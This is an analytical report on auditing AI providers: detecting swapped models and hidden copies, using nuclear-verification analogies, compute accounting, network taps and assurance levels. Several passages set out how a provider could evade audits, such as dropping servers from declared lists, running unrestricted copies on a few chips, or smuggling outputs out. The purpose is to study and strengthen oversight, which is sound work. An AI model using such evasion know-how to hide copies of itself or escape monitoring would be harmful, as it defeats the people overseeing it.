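So far, the tests have not been tried on a provider that was trying to avoid detection. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built three swapped services, all of which answered every request with a substitute model and made no attempt to recognize the tests. *API-TAIL* created its partial swaps by mixing stored answers from two models. These experiments are still useful for measuring error rates.

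A better trial needs a provider that agrees to cheat. A third party would pick 20 weeks out of 40 at random and keep the list secret. In those weeks, a team at the provider that knew the audit methods would swap the model in one of the four ways in the table, using only traffic from customers who had agreed to take part. Several groups of auditors, each using a different method, would report every week whether they thought the model had changed. In the other 20 weeks, the provider would continue routine software updates and filter changes, because false alarms after ordinary changes are the main objection to outside tests.

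Twenty swaps are enough to show whether a method is any good, but not whether it is nearly perfect. If one group caught all 20, we could be 95% confident that its true detection rate was at least 86%. The most useful result would be how many swaps the outside testers caught in the weeks when the provider tried to treat them differently from other customers. If they missed most of those swaps, regulators would have a strong reason to demand access to providers' records. If they caught nearly all of them, cheap tests by outsiders might be enough for most commercial products.

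## Whether every copy in use is covered

A blind trial would measure how often auditors notice a swapped model in traffic they can test. It would not solve the problem of completeness, which is that a copy of the model may be on a machine the auditors don't know about, because a comparison gives information only about the items presented for it.

### Counting warheads

Until it expired in February 2026, the New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed launchers. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) notes that the treaty left out short-range weapons, of which the US government estimates Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000. The treaty also did not limit the number of warheads in storage.

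DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, revive an idea from the early 1990s that would extend the count to stored warheads. The host declares how many warheads it has and receives exactly that many "Buddy Tags" from the other side. Attaching the tags to the warheads could raise safety problems, so the host keeps one near each warhead instead. Inspectors announce a visit at short notice, and traffic in and out of the site stops. The host then has to present one tag for every warhead there. A motion sensor in each tag shows whether it has moved more than a meter since the announcement, so the host can't truck in tags from another site undetected.

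Suppose a country declares 1,000 warheads but has 1,100, spread evenly over ten declared sites. Each site then holds 110 warheads and 100 tags, and a single inspection exposes the excess. If the country keeps all 100 extra warheads at one of the ten sites, an inspection of one site chosen at random has a 10% chance of finding them. If it moves them to a secret site, inspections of the declared sites will never find them.

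DeLand and colleagues acknowledge that tags can't directly detect hidden stockpiles. They argue that tags still help, because a cheating country would need a parallel system of storage, guards and maintenance, which costs money and gives satellites and informants more to find. Critics also pointed out that a host could leave mock-ups beside the tags and hide the real warheads. DeLand and colleagues suggest putting seals on the containers, or measuring a random sample to confirm that the warheads are real.

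### Why copies of a model are harder to count

Moving a warhead to a secret site leaves a gap where it was stored, but copying a model leaves the original in place. A one-terabyte model takes about 80 seconds to copy over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. A digital tag inside the model file would not distinguish a copy from the original, because the provider would copy the tag along with the weights.

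Inspectors under New START could also rule out a warhead by checking that an object the host declared non-nuclear was not giving off neutrons. Weights on a disk give off no such signal, and once the provider encrypts them they look like any other data. An auditor could rule out a hidden copy on one server by filling all of its memory and disks with random data, then requiring the server to return random pieces faster than it could fetch them from elsewhere. Only a server that had deleted everything else could do this. The test takes the server out of service for a while, and it works only on servers the auditor knows about.

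Many copies are also never offered through a public service. Brundage and colleagues write that, besides its main product, a large developer may have saved versions from training, research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, weights sent to a customer's own data center, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. Auditing only the most visible or best-behaved of a developer's systems is a mistake they call "portfolio blindness", a form of abstraction error.

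Which copies matter depends on the finding. A backup on a disk matters a great deal to a finding about theft, but not to one about how often the public product refuses dangerous requests. A copy has to run on chips to do anything, and chips are expensive and heavy and use a lot of power. Proposals for checking that every copy is covered therefore mostly count chips and computing time instead of copies.

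### A perfect sample from an incomplete list

Suppose a provider gives its auditor a list of 10,000 servers, and 1% of them run a model other than the audited one. An auditor who checks 299 randomly chosen servers with a reliable method has a 95% chance of finding at least one that runs a different model.

If the provider takes those 100 servers off the list, the remaining 9,900 all run the audited model, and the auditor has no chance of finding a bad server even by checking every one. An auditor who reported "95% confidence that fewer than 1% of servers run another model" would be wrong about the company's servers as a whole, even though the statement is true of the servers on the list.

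The auditor can do better with a list the provider didn't write. The chip manufacturer knows how many chips it shipped, and a cloud company's invoices show how much computing time the provider rented. Suppose the manufacturer's records list the serial number of every chip it sold to the provider, and the provider has left 2% of them off its own list. If the auditor picks 149 serial numbers at random from the sales records and asks to see each chip, there is a 95% chance that at least one will be missing from the provider's list. Financial auditors look for unrecorded debts in much the same way, starting from outside documents and checking whether the company's books include them. Sampling the sales records would still miss chips the provider bought through a front company.

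### How inspectors missed undeclared nuclear sites

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the record of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries with civilian nuclear programs aren't using the material for weapons. The agency's earlier system concentrated on sites that countries had declared, and it repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Governments then greatly strengthened the system, making it much easier for inspectors to investigate suspicious sites, often after tips from national intelligence agencies.

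Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest version of each type of nuclear verification. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because there were at most a few known attempts at serious cheating for those systems to catch, and undiscovered violations would not be in the record.

Baker recommends two preparations for AI. Researchers need to develop affordable chip inspection methods that protect secrets. Governments should also build a limited inspection system early, with legal powers they can extend when the political will arises, because all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. Baker argues that with these preparations, the main difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors managed. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which was arguably more sensitive than the location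 of a data center.

Baker's argument is about training models on thousands of specialized chips. It supports the idea that inspectors could find a secret data center, but offers much less support for the idea that they could find one extra copy of a model in a data center they already visit.

### Accounting for the computing time

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into declared and undeclared uses of computing. For declared uses, inspectors check that the reports are accurate and that the reported work complies with the rules. For undeclared uses, they have to search for hidden work in known data centers and for data centers that haven't been disclosed. A cheater will exploit the weakest of these checks, so excellent checks of declared models add little if nobody searches for undeclared ones.

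Compute accounting is a way to check for hidden work in known data centers. The provider declares how its chips' time was used, and the auditor checks whether the declared hours add up to the total available. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips. Over 30 days they provide 7.2 million chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip running for an hour). The provider declares 5 million for answering customers, 1.5 million for training, 400,000 for testing and 200,000 for idle time and repairs. That leaves 100,000 chip-hours unexplained, equal to about 139 chips running for all 30 days.

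The auditor can't simply trust the declared figures, because a provider could hide work by overstating how long its declared work took. Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning samples of the declared work on trusted chips and using power meters and other sensors in the data center. Declared work that looks unnecessarily slow, or chips that draw more power than the work requires, would suggest that something else is running. But an honest provider's software may also be inefficient, and Baker and colleagues list working out how fast a given job should run among the unsolved problems.

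This method can find large uses of computing much more easily than small ones. Baker and colleagues designed their proposals for activities that use thousands of chips for months, and accept that a small fraction of computing may go unexplained. One server with eight high-end chips can hold a model of several hundred gigabytes and serve it to a small group of favored customers. In the example, it would use 0.08% of the month's chip-hours, far less than the 1.4% that the provider couldn't explain. Compute accounting could therefore reveal a secret training run and still miss an unrestricted copy of a finished model.

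### Watching the traffic

Monitoring a data center's network traffic is better suited to small copies. A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. If auditors tapped every link between a group of servers and the outside world, they would have a record of every answer that left by cable, including any the provider omitted from its own log.

To protect customers and trade secrets, the taps could give the auditor only hashes of the traffic. The provider would keep the traffic itself, and the auditor would sample it and rerun the samples on a sealed machine, as with the provider's own records. Traffic that no declared request could explain would be a reason to investigate. This combines recomputation with a log the provider can't edit.

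Answers are short pieces of text, so taps on the outside links could keep up with them. Chips training a model together exchange far more data, and Baker and colleagues expect that tapping all of it would require redesigned hardware beside the chips. Taps can read traffic only if it is unencrypted or they have the keys, and sharing the keys could weaken the data center's security. A cheater might also smuggle answers out by radio or along the power lines. Taps on the outside links would miss a copy used only by other programs inside the data center, so the auditor would have to tap smaller groups of servers to catch it.

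### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover both declared and undeclared uses. The table shows how each layer might reveal undeclared computing and how they assessed that layer's state in July 2025.

| Layer | How it could reveal undeclared computing | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of all their work, or stop working without a license | Researchers have often broken such features | Basic versions exist, but probably aren't secure enough |
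| Network taps | Traffic doesn't match the declared work | The strongest taps need new hardware | Needs development |
| Power meters and other sensors | Declared work doesn't explain the power used | Imprecise | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Ready to set up |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts conflict, or somebody lets something slip | Staff may lie successfully | Simple, with precedents |
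| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal a violation | Other countries can't easily check the evidence | Already in use for other treaties |

Sensors and taps don't help with a data center nobody has declared. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, though this would be harder for the millions already sold. Chips or servers that stop working without a license are another option, but whoever controlled the licenses could abuse that power. Inspectors could also use satellite images and suppliers' records to find suspicious sites, but a country could put a data center underground or divide the work among many small ones.

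The layers that are ready rely on people, and large projects involve many: Google DeepMind listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models. If 50 people know about a hidden project and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With five people, it is about 10%. A secret data center needs builders, electricians and suppliers, while one engineer might be able to start an extra copy on an existing server. Whistleblowers therefore protect well against hidden buildings but much less well against hidden copies.

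### What each level of audit admits it can miss

Brundage and colleagues apply a similar range of methods to company audits. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and state what an audit at each level can't detect. The dates for the levels are their January 2026 estimates, and those for the top two assumed that large investments would begin soon.

| Level | Length of audit | What it can't detect | Estimated cost | Expected readiness |
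|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Undisclosed systems or training runs, differences between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Months | Problems in systems the auditors didn't sample, undisclosed training runs, "shadow" systems, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties, tampered hardware supplies | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
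| AAL-4 | Continuous | Entirely new evasion methods, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

AAL-2 auditors are supposed to confirm that the models they examine are the ones in use, partly by developing statistical signatures of those models. But Brundage and colleagues say an audit at this level can't detect shadow systems. An auditor can therefore confirm that the public product is the audited model without knowing whether an unrestricted copy is also running.

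AAL-3 auditors could detect large undisclosed training runs if the compute accounting were good enough. Only AAL-4 is meant to detect relatively small hidden uses of models, including copies with their safeguards removed. It would require attested hardware, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several independent audit teams, and rewards for staff who report unexplained computing. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Even if every company did this, auditors would have no reliable way to find a deliberately hidden copy.

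Putting auditors inside the company might narrow this gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators and committed his company to having them without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, the two companies and four others signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported.

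Evaluators who work in a company every day could hear about an internal project that an annual visitor would miss. But to judge whether every copy in use is covered, they would need to see the records of every job on every group of chips, including rented ones, and to ask about anything they couldn't identify. Access to one model before its release would not show them this.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

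*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's tools one by one. The closest to a remedy for incomplete lists is the physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear site reports every item of nuclear material it holds. An AI developer or data center would report all its chips, servers and networking equipment in confidence. Krawec rates the feasibility of this as low at present because no central body has the power to demand such reports. That is a strong objection to a worldwide system but a weaker one to a national system, since a government can require companies in its own territory to report their equipment. The reports would also need to be checked against sales records, because the provider writes them and could leave equipment out.

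*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) raises a more basic objection. It considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare all training runs above a certain size. The information inspectors need to detect cheating could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its chips and which data centers serve its military. Better analysis tools make this worse because they extract more secrets from the same data. A government may therefore share less, which leaves more uncertainty about cheating. Opponents of the agreement can then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

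Daley argues that technical experts alone can't decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments. The two sides couldn't agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to distinguish from earthquakes. Governments would have to make a similar judgment about how large a hidden AI project inspectors must be able to find.

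Daley concludes that "We will not prove the negative" and that inspectors should aim to detect serious cheating early enough to respond. This is a sound standard for a treaty. Spying is less of a concern in an ordinary company audit, where courts can punish an auditor who leaks secrets. But a small hidden copy may be more serious there than under a treaty on training runs, because eight chips are too few to train a leading model but enough to run one without safeguards for someone who wants help with a weapon.

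### Measuring what an honest provider can't explain

Auditors could run a first experiment with a cooperative, honest provider. They would spend a month in its data center, compare its declared work with power readings and network traffic, and measure how much computing they couldn't explain. If 3% of an honest provider's computing typically went unexplained, compute accounting alone could not reliably detect a hidden project much smaller than that.

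The provider would then hide some copies. A small team would run one on eight chips, another on 100 and a third on 1,000, some in the declared data center and some in an undeclared rented building. Auditors would search with different combinations of taps, sensors and interviews. To measure false alarms, some would search data centers where nobody had hidden anything. The main result would be the smallest deployment that each combination could find reliably.

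To test whether undeclared buildings are covered, a chip manufacturer could provide its sales records and the auditors could try to locate 299 chips chosen at random from them. If they found all 299, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the chips in those records were missing. If they could not find 30 of them, sales records would be a poor basis for a complete list, at least for chips already sold.

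Auditors could then report their coverage as a number, for example that they would probably have found any undeclared copy running on 500 chips or more. A regulator could decide whether that was enough given the model's danger, and it probably wouldn't be for a model that could help somebody build a weapon.
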